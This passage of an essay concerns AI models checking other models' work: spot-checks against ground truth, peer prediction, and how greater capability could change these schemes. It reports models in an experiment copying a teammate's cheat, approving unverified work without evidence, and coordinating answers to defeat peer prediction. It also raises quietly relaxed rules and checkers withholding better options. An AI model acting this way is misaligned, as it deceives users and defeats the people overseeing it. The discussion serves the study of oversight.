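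Occasional checks against the truth may work better. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) compares many peer-prediction methods with a simpler scheme that checks some answers against a trusted evaluation and pays for the rest unconditionally. The simpler scheme gives stronger incentives for honesty and needs fewer trusted evaluations. A consumer organisation could have a lawyer read a random sample of the leases that the models approved. The lawyer can find a hidden fee, but can't tell whether a better agent could have negotiated a lower rent.

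### What would change with more capable models

It looks as if better training could stop models from copying a teammate's cheat and from continuing to approve unverified work after the reward has ended. One model already resisted copying the cheat, and the three models in Cahyono's experiment responded very differently to an audit. More capable models might also notice when a rule is impossible to follow and tell the user instead of quietly relaxing it.

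It is harder to predict what will happen to shared mistakes. Future models will answer today's test questions correctly, but so far, as models have improved, their remaining mistakes have become more alike. If superhuman models shared a false belief, people might be unable to discover it by comparing the models' answers. Small models with independent errors are useful as extra judges now, but only for work they can understand.

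The incentive problems don't depend on how capable the models are. Models are rewarded for blind approval whenever the work is usually right and nobody asks for evidence, and coordinated answers defeat peer prediction for mathematical reasons. Greater capability could make coordination easier, since a model that can predict how others will answer can coordinate with less communication. Wiping memories might then be less effective than it was in Cahyono's experiment, where the models seem to have relied on a record of their past actions.

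When a user can confirm the price of a purchase, such as a flight, she can avoid some of these problems by asking the checker for a better offer instead of an opinion. This would work even if both models were far more capable than she is. But a checker that finds nothing may have missed a better flight or withheld it.
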